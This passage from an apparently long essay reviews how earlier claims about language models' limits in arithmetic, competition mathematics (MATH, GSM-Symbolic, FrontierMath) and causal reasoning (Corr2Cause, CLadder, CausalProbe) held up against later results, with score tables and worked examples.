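Later models could do ordinary five-digit sums without any such training. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) 100 problems at each length from one to five digits, and it scored 99% or 100% on addition and at least 96% on subtraction. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used its own set of simple sums to test models that had only been pre-trained. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 100% of the additions right, and Google's Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%. Both have fewer parameters than the version of GPT-3 that got only half of OpenAI's two-digit sums right. The two sets of sums may differ in difficulty,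 but the number of parameters alone evidently does not determine accuracy, and later developers trained on far more text.

### One multiplication, step by step

Multiplication needs many more intermediate results than addition. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a person computes 16 products of single digits and adds them up by position. The table shows this for 4,786 × 3,927, with position 0 for the units, position 1 for the tens and so on.

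| Position | Single-digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×7 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8×7, 6×2 | 68 | 4 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7×7, 8×2, 6×9 | 119 | 7 | 126 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4×7, 7×2, 8×9, 6×3 | 132 | 12 | 144 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 4×2, 7×9, 8×3 | 95 | 14 | 109 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 4×9, 7×3 | 57 | 10 | 67 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
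| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits read 18,794,622 from bottom to top. Each row's digit is the remainder when its total is divided by 10, and the carry is the quotient.

The first and last digits are easy. The units digit depends only on 6×7, and the leading digit follows from a rough estimate, since 4.8 thousand times 3.9 thousand is a little under 19 million. The middle digits have no such shortcut. The digit in position 3 depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry, and the digit in position 4 depends on 13 of the 16 products.

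A model that answers unaided has to do all this within the fixed amount of computation it performs before each token. It normally writes from left to right, so it must also write the leading digits before it has written down any carries. Writing the answer backwards would help only partly, because the digit 4 in position 3 does not record that the carry was 14. The model must recompute the carry or have stored it internally.

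Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. To multiply 4,786 by 3,927, the model can write four lines, 4,786×7 = 33,502, 4,786×20 = 95,720, 4,786×900 = 4,307,400 and 4,786×3,000 = 14,358,000, and then add them. Each line needs only four single-digit products.

### The thesis of "Faith and Fate"

*Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, May 2023) used long multiplication to support a general claim about transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. The paper covers three tasks that each require many steps that depend on earlier ones: long multiplication, logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, and an optimisation problem in which the solver picks numbers from a list to reach the highest sum without picking two adjacent numbers.

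They drew each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which each intermediate result is a point with arrows connecting it to the results it depends on. The table above is such a graph in another form. A larger graph means a harder problem, so the researchers could plot accuracy against difficulty on all three tasks. According to Qiu and colleagues, accuracy fell rapidly as the tasks became harder.

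Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GPT-4. The model got 99% of one-digit multiplications right, then 82% at two digits, 43% at three, 13% at four and 5% at five. Its accuracy on division fell from 94% to zero. The test used 100 problems at each length, so the middle figures could be off by several points.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems, once with only the answers and once with written steps. In both cases the model became nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training set and failed on larger ones. Its wrong answers often had the right first and last digits, which a model can get from a few digits of the input.

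From this they argued that transformers solve such problems by recognising pieces of a computation that resemble pieces in their training data and joining them together, without having learned a procedure that would work at any size. Razeghi and colleagues' finding about common numbers fits this well. The narrow part of the thesis describes the models of 2023. The strong part is the claim that transformers trained in the usual way will keep behaving like this, and later results can test it.

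### Training on written steps, then removing them

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching four-by-four-digit multiplication to a two-layer transformer, using the same 80,800 examples for both. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model saw only the two numbers and the answer. It got about 1% of new problems right, and neither longer training nor a 12-layer model improved the result.

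In the second method, implicit chain of thought, the training examples at first included the partial products and running sums. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the numbers and the answer remained and the model had to do the calculation internally. After 13 passes, it solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

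Bai and colleagues then examined what each model had learned. The ordinary model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the middle four. In the successful model, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the products it needed. The total in each row of the table, including the carry, was also much easier to read from this model's internal state.

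They argue that ordinary training gives the model no useful signal about the middle digits, so it settles into a solution that gets the first and last digits right and then cannot improve by small adjustments. To test this, they trained the two-layer model to also predict the running total at each position. It reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

This weakens the strong part of Dziri and colleagues' thesis. The 80,800 examples are about a tenth of a percent of all pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model could not have looked up its answers, and its internal steps resemble the school method. A transformer can therefore carry out the procedure, at least for numbers of one size. But Bai and colleagues tested only the size they had trained on, so their experiment does not show whether the model would succeed on larger sizes, where Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 had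 failed.

Their remark that size does not help also needs qualification. They base it on the 12-layer model and on MathGLM, an earlier model with 2 billion parameters, which they say still plateaued at 95%. That score is far above 1% and would pass a 90% threshold, but size may not be the reason, because Qiu and colleagues say MathGLM's developers taught it step by step.

### Unaided multiplication in 2026

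In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured how well 13 recent models multiply when told to answer immediately. They state that most models get more than 90% of three-digit problems right and that five-digit problems are beyond frontier models. For four-digit problems, they gave each model the same 1,000 problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt.

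Four models scored above 90%: Qwen3.5-397B (99.3%), GPT-5.5 (98.5%), Gemini 3 Flash (96.0%) and Kimi K2.5 (92.0%). Llama 4 Maverick came next with 77.0%, then Claude Opus 4.5 with 71.8%. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 scored lowest, with 33.2% and 31.5%.

GPT-5.5's score may be too high. OpenAI's interface did not let the researchers force an immediate answer, so they discarded replies that contained written reasoning, and the remaining problems may have been easier. The same applies to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-397B does not have this problem, but its score varied with the setup. It scored 99.3% through an online service, 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves, and zero with no examples in the prompt.

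Bai and colleagues had noted that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using a hidden calculator. The model that scored above 90% had none, because the researchers ran it on their own machines.

Size alone is a poor explanation for these scores. Qwen3.5-397B is less than twice as large as Qwen3-235B, which scored 69.6%, and the two differ in more than size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Developers may also have added arithmetic to the training data, in which case the models were not strictly unaided. The scores do show where the limit lies. In 2023 GPT-4 got 43% at three digits and 13% at four, and by July 2026 the best models handled four and failed at five. The limit had moved by a digit or two, but accuracy still collapsed with length, as Dziri and colleagues had described.

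### Written steps, calculators and code

Writing out the steps raises the limit much further. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested mid-2025 models with reasoning at its highest setting and at its lowest, or off. It counted an answer as correct only if the first 15 significant digits were correct.

| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
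|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% |

Each row compares one model with itself, so the gain comes from the reasoning and not from size. GPT-5 gained more than 80 points on multiplication. Reasoning does not guarantee such a gain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than half the products right even at its highest setting. GPT-5 also remained weak at longer calculations, scoring 46.8% on exponentiation and 34.4% on standard deviations.

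A model that can use a calculator or run a short program can still make mistakes by not using the tool, miscopying the numbers or writing the request in the wrong form. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* already included calls to programs in its GPT-3 prompts in 2022.

### Scoring record: addition

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
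|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: GPT-2 (narrow) and any pure language model (strong) cannot add three and five | "Three plus five equals" | Not needed | GPT-3, May 2020, 100% on two-digit sums; no lag | Nothing found at this size | Dissolved by scale |
| Brown and colleagues, May 2020: GPT-3 gets 9% of five-digit additions right (narrow) | 2,000 random sums | Not established | GPT-4, a 2023 model, in a test published in 2026; lag at most six years | Some longer sums: GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, 76.6% | Dissolved by scale, by inference |
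| *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, February 2021: no increase in size or data will let models add numbers of untrained lengths (strong) | Training on some lengths, testing on others | "Tutor" method, August 2022, up to 30 digits; lag 18 months | None found | Ordinary fine-tuning on short sums | Dissolved with aids |

### Scoring record: multiplication

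| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, May 2020: GPT-3 gets 29% of two-digit multiplications right (narrow) | 2,000 random products | Not established | Most models tested, above 90% even at three digits, July 2026; lag at most six years | Nothing found at this size | Dissolved by scale, by inference |
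| Dziri and colleagues, May 2023: transformers match fragments of seen computations and fail as problems grow (strong) | Multiplication by number of digits | GPT-5 with long reasoning, October 2025, 97.8% on a different set; lag 29 months | Four digits: four of 13 models, July 2026; five digits: none | Five digits at once | Dissolved with aids |
| Bai and colleagues, October 2025: ordinary fine-tuning fails at four-by-four digits (narrow) | 1,000 held-out products | Same paper, with written steps gradually removed, 100% | Not reached by the small models tested | Middle digits under ordinary fine-tuning | Dissolved with aids |

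## Mathematics problems: the 2021 claim that larger models would not be enough

Solving a mathematics problem, unlike doing a plain sum, requires choosing a method before carrying it out. In March 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a test of this ability in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* and judged that larger models alone would not pass it.

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, of which 5,000 are reserved for testing. They cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. One of the simpler problems asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from six marbles: one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is 7, with one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. It would be 15 if all the marbles were different. A harder problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two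 complex solutions to x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2. A program marks only the final answer.

The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and worked by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. The best two got 18, and one of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The trend and the 10³⁵ parameters

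The best model, the largest GPT-2, got 6.9% of the test problems right after extra training on 23 gigabytes of exercises and on MATH's own training problems. A GPT-2 with a fifteenth as many parameters, trained the same way, got 5.4%. The full-size GPT-3 got 5.2%, but it had only eight solved examples in its prompt and none of the extra training.

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in size would keep adding the same number of percentage points to accuracy, about 1.3 based on GPT-2's figures. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. They called this impractical and concluded that, if the scaling trend continued, large gains would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

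That condition matters because the trend comes from four small models that differ in size by a factor of 15, and the estimate extends it to a model nearly 10²⁶ times the size of the largest.

Training on the extra exercises raised the smallest GPT-2 to about the level of a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on them, so the right data could substitute for many parameters. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that early mistakes made the rest of the solution go wrong, and thought that written steps could become useful once models made fewer mistakes.

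### The forecasts for 2022 to 2025

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH and three other tests at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025. The second figure surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress.

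On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google researchers published a score of 50.3%, which had been very unlikely under the forecast.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which might excuse their error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, and its software had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who had taken part in the Hypermind contest, commented that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

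Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded predictions to check this against, but he recalls at least one person calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A commenter on his post suggested looking at how scores on earlier tests had changed after publication. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

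### What Google changed in Minerva

The 50.3% came from Minerva, the model presented in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built it in three sizes from PaLM, Google's general language model. Minerva kept PaLM's transformer design and had no calculator or other tools.

The researchers did change Minerva's training data, continuing its training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages, processed so that the formulas stayed intact. On MATH, Minerva wrote out its steps, following four solved examples in the prompt. For the highest scores, it attempted each problem 64 or 256 times, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This majority vote works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, while right ones reach the same answer.

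The table shows the results on MATH and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva with voting | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva | GSM8K: Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

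Increasing size alone improved MATH scores little. The smallest Minerva, without voting, beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. On GSM8K, size accounted for most of the improvement, and the mathematical data added only 2.3 points to the largest model's score. The table does not show the effect of written steps separately. Its scores also count an answer as correct whenever the final result matches, even if the steps before it are wrong.

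### From 50% to above 90%

A year later the best score was 69.6%. It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Steinhardt put the gain at 18 points and guessed that about 6 came from a larger and better-trained model, 2 from the additional data that usually comes with larger models, and 8 from training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions. The forecasters had adjusted by then, and his own forecast from July 2022 was slightly too high.

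A comment under the same post reports 84.3% in August 2023 for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs. One of the benchmark's makers replied that this should not count, because the competitions ban calculators and a program can solve many of the harder problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

OpenAI announced o1, its first model with reasoning training, in September 2024 and reported a MATH score of 94.8%. By 2025 the best scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, were above 97%.

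The date when models matched the six students on MATH depends on which score is used for comparison. Minerva passed the weakest student's score of 40% within 15 months of the paper. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter passed the students' average of 72% after 29 months. The best two students scored 90%, which Steinhardt uses as the level of an expert. o1 had passed that by September 2024, 42 months after the paper. The scoring record below uses 90%.

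### Whether the 2021 judgement was right

The evidence on size supports Hendrycks and colleagues. The largest PaLM had about 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 and scored only two points more, although it lacked GPT-2's special training. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest PaLM reaches 40% at roughly 10¹⁹ parameters, far below 10³⁵ but still out of reach. Each big improvement in the score came with a change besides size, such as mathematical text, voting, or training on worked solutions. Reasoning training, which took the score above 90%, is a new training method of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues had said would be needed.

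"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that researchers would have to find "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", but much less than a breakthrough was enough to reach 50%. Fifteen months later, Minerva passed 40% with an existing design, better data and a majority vote over its own answers. Size also helped a great deal once those changes were in place. With voting, the largest Minerva scored twice as high as the smallest, even though it had received less than a sixth as much of the extra training. Writing out the steps lowered GPT-2's score but became standard in the much larger models that followed, so size may have made it useful.

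The literal claim, that adding parameters would not be enough, has held up. But it was a poor guide to how long MATH would stay difficult for models, because the extrapolation depended on the training data and the way of answering staying the same, and both turned out to be fairly easy to change. How much of the later progress came from size is unknown, since OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or o1.

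### GSM-Symbolic: the same questions with different details

High scores on public tests also raise doubts about whether models solve the problems or remember them. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, public since 2021, need only the four basic operations. By 2024, GPT-4o was getting 95.2% of them right. *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models were relying on memory by changing the questions.

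They turned 100 of the test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each. They ran 25 models on these tests, prompting each with eight examples worked out step by step.

Some further variants added one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a second price drop and a discount on large bills in a question about the cost of a 60-minute phone call. Another variant, called NoOp, added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

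| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The three changes support this conclusion to very different degrees.

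Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models, and o1-mini's score rose. In 2025, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected that the statistical test behind the reported drops wrongly treated a model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, although 100 questions are a small sample. A model that would get 90% of such questions right in the long run will often score three points higher or lower on any particular hundred. When the test allows for this, the drops are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they do not adopt those assumptions themselves.

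GSM-Symbolic also reports that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, which would happen if the originals had leaked into training data. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would show the same pattern. In the full results, five base models have the same GSM-Symbolic score, to the decimal, as their instruction-trained versions, which is unlikely if the researchers ran them separately.

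Extra clauses make a question harder for anyone, so lower scores on such questions are weak evidence that a model is not reasoning. Extra clauses also hardly affected o1-preview, which got 94.0% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause and found that it did no better on questions with two. They suggested from this that more training data would not improve reasoning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model.

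The NoOp result is the strongest. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-mini lost 27, which is too much to be chance. The numbers in the questions were small, so arithmetic was not the problem. Most models did no better when shown eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement. School problems rarely include useless information, so a reader may assume that every detail matters, but this does not explain every mistake. When one question gave today's prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview calculated last year's bill. The paper gives no human scores for comparison.

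The newest model in the study, o1-preview from September 2024, was also the best on NoOp, so the results apply to that year's models and show a trend of improvement. Wu and colleagues' 2026 trap questions suggest that misleading details still cause errors, but those questions test something slightly different.

### FrontierMath in 2026

Once the best models scored above 90% on MATH and GSM8K, neither test distinguished them well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a much harder set of unpublished problems whose hardest group is Tier 4. Models may search the web and run code, so any pass counts as a pass with aids.

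When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI reported 97.6%, and wrote that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

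OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, so its models might have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 to check for this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI did not have and 25% of those it did. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but there are too few problems to settle the question.

The 38% and 98% scores are not directly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version of Tier 4, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. Earlier models may have lost marks on faulty questions.

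Forecasters also underestimated progress on this test. In May 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. Astra's result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because OpenAI attributes the model to work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Scoring record

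| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2021: GPT-2 and GPT-3 score at most 6.9% (narrow), and more parameters will not be enough if the trend continues (strong) | MATH | o1 with reasoning training, 94.8%, by September 2024; lag at most 42 months | None found | Nothing found on MATH | Dissolved with aids |
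| Mirzadeh and colleagues, October 2024: models lose accuracy when names and numbers change (narrow) | GSM-Symbolic | GPT-4o with written steps, 94.9%, in the same paper; no lag | None found | Smaller models of 2024 | Dissolved with aids |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, October 2024: irrelevant statements mislead models (narrow), because they imitate reasoning steps instead of reasoning (strong) | GSM-Symbolic, NoOp variant | None found; best 77.4%, o1-preview | None found | NoOp questions, as of 2024; later models unknown | Partly dissolved |

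## Causal reasoning

Many causal questions need little arithmetic, but choosing which numbers to compare is hard because a record of what happened does not always show what an action would do. Marcus remarked in 2020 that GPT-2 lacked a sense of causality. From 2023, researchers built larger tests that draw on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who sorts causal questions into three levels.

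### Pearl's three levels

Suppose Anna keeps a diary of her headaches and notes when she takes an aspirin.

The first level is seeing an association, such as how often Anna's headaches end within an hour when she takes an aspirin. She can find this by counting entries in the diary.

The second level is acting, which covers questions such as whether Anna's headache will end sooner if she takes an aspirin now. Her diary can mislead her here. If she takes aspirin only for her worst headaches, those headaches may last longer than the others even though aspirin shortens every one of them. To find out, she would have to compare equally bad headaches, or toss a coin to decide when to take a tablet.

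The third level is imagining what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Anna took an aspirin and her headache ended. A randomized trial can show how much aspirin helps on average, but not whether her headache would have ended anyway. For that, she needs an account of how her headaches develop and how aspirin acts on them.

Questions at one level cannot be answered from the level below without some assumption about causes. Researchers often draw such assumptions as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly causes the second. In Anna's graph, arrows run from the headache's severity to both the aspirin and the headache's duration, and from the aspirin to the duration. Given this graph, she should compare headaches of equal severity to estimate the aspirin's effect on duration.

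### The claim that models are "causal parrots"

Pearl has dismissed large models as "castles in the air" with no foundations. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) examined that remark in *Causal Parrots* and concluded that large language models "cannot be causal".

Zečević and colleagues start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observations cannot determine causal facts without added causal assumptions. If text only recorded observations, no amount of it would teach a model about causes. But they point out that text also contains statements about causes. A researcher could work out that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many cities, or could read it in an encyclopaedia. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is drawing on written statements about causes. Because people also write false things about causes,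 the model is sometimes wrong.

The theorem is not enough to support the claim. It limits people too, since Anna cannot infer the effect of aspirin from her diary without an assumption either. It also does not apply to a question that states its own assumptions, for example by describing the causal graph. Answering such a question requires a derivation, which the theorem does not rule out. The conjecture about recitation is harder to dismiss, but testing it requires questions whose answers nobody has written down.

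### Questions that a model can answer from memory

A model trained on thousands of sentences linking smoking to lung cancer can correctly answer that smoking causes lung cancer, but it may be unable to work out from data on two unfamiliar variables whether one causes the other. Causal tests are hard to interpret mainly because a high score can reflect either ability.

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models scored 97% on cause–effect pairs, where the model must say which of two things causes the other, and 92% on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a changed situation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite these figures in *CLadder* as the basis for claims that models understand causality well, but object that most of the tasks draw on knowledge from the training text and do not require formal inference.

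COPA, a test from 2011, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answered 99.1% of the questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Scores like this show that models recall common causal facts well. That doesn't make the scores suspect, since a child would also answer such questions from experience.

### CausalProbe-2024: questions about later news

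One way to separate the two abilities is to ask about events after a model's training data ends. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used BBC and Guardian articles published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The newest of the four models it tested had training data up to August 2023. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. The hard version adds false cause–effect pairs as wrong options.

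The table shows each model's accuracy when it answered directly. e-CARE uses text from before 2020, and ChatGPT generated the text of CausalNet.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe-2024, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
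| CausalProbe-2024, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that models recall causal knowledge but cannot reason to new causal conclusions. Asking the models to write out their steps changed their CausalProbe scores by at most two points, and sometimes lowered them.

The drop is real, but its cause is unclear. Chi and colleagues attribute it to the freshness of the text and state that accuracy falls steadily as the text gets newer. But in their results, three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. The tests also differ in difficulty. The hard version of CausalProbe contains deliberate traps. Any errors GPT-3.5 made in writing the questions would also lower every model's score, although Chi and colleagues describe quality checks. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of question, written in the same way, about articles from before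 and after the cut-off.

New articles can also describe familiar causes. A flood in February 2024 is a new event, but a model has read about many earlier floods. A model therefore can't recall the articles in CausalProbe-2024, but it can still recall the general facts behind them.

Chi and colleagues also argue from principle, noting that the order of words in a sentence, which a language model follows, need not match the order of causes. That is true, but it does not follow that the model confuses the two orders. "The school closed because it rained" puts the effect first, but a model that writes this sentence has still stated the cause correctly.

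### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

A cleaner way to rule out memory is to remove the subject matter. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with Corr2Cause, a benchmark whose variables are called A, B, C and so on. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a proposed causal relation follows.

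A small question of this type has three variables and no hidden ones. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

Since A and B are independent, no arrow joins them. Arrows must join A with C and B with C, and these can point in four ways:

- A causes C, and C causes B.
- B causes C, and C causes A.
- C causes both A and B.
- A and B both cause C.

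In the first three cases A and B would correlate, either because one causes the other through C or because they share a cause. Only the fourth fits, so the answer is yes. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet the lawn but occur independently.

If A and B instead correlate and become independent only when C is held fixed, the first three graphs fit and the fourth does not. A directly causes C in just one of the three, so the conclusion no longer follows and the answer is no. Most of the 1,162 test questions have five or six variables and far more possible graphs.

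About 85% of the answers are "no", so a program that always says no would be 85% accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the true yes answers it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guessing at random scores 20.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models, a much smaller one called BART, scored 33.4. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because one GPT-3 version scored 26.4 by answering yes to everything, less than three points below GPT-4. Prompts with worked reasoning did not change this result. This is good evidence for the narrow claim that the language models of early 2023 could not do this task.

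Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 206,000 training questions. The best one, RoBERTa-Large, scored 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the proposed relations and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Renaming variables doesn't change the causal relations between them, so these models had evidently learned mostly about the wording of the questions.

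Reasoning models did much better without fine-tuning. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) gave models a prompt that spells out the PC algorithm, a standard method that works much like the solution above. The steps are to remove the arrows between independent variables, find the pairs that share an effect, settle the remaining directions, and check the proposed relation against every graph that still fits. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3.

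They then gave each of the four stages its own prompt and used a small program to pass the results from one to the next. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 79.8 and o3-mini to 83.8. This is a large improvement on 2023, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because GPT-4 had not received the same instructions. The models also followed a procedure they had been given, though students in a statistics course do the same.

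### CLadder: calculating with a given graph

CLadder gives the model a causal graph to use, whereas Corr2Cause requires the model to find the graph. Jin, Chen and colleagues generated 10,112 yes-or-no questions for CLadder across Pearl's three levels, with half the answers yes and half no. Each question describes a few variables, states which ones affect which, and gives the probabilities needed for the answer.

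One of their examples asks whether vaccination makes death more likely. Vulnerability to the disease affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and half the population is vulnerable. The question gives these death rates:

| Group | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Strong people | 1% | 5.8% |
| Everyone | 5% | 4.5% |

The bottom row suggests that vaccination is harmful, but it answers a first-level question. Vaccinated people may die more often because vulnerable people are more likely to seek the vaccine, just as Anna takes aspirin for her worst headaches. The second-level question is what would happen if people were vaccinated regardless of their vulnerability. To answer it, the model must compare like with like and weight each group by its share of the population. Pearl writes "do" for an action:

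P(death | do(vaccinate)) − P(death | do(not vaccinate)) = 0.5 × (4% − 7%) + 0.5 × (1% − 5.8%) = −3.9 percentage points

Vaccination lowers the risk of death, so the answer is no. The example contains a mistake, because no weighted average of 4% and 1% can equal 5%, and no weighted average of 7% and 5.8% can equal 4.5%. The mistake doesn't affect the answer, since the formula does not use the bottom row.

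Some questions use implausible causes, such as smoking affecting ear shape, and others use invented words, such as "zory" and "qixy", so that models can rely less on memory. The table gives the 2023 scores by level. "Guided steps" means a prompt that led GPT-4 through six stages, from reading the graph to the final calculation.

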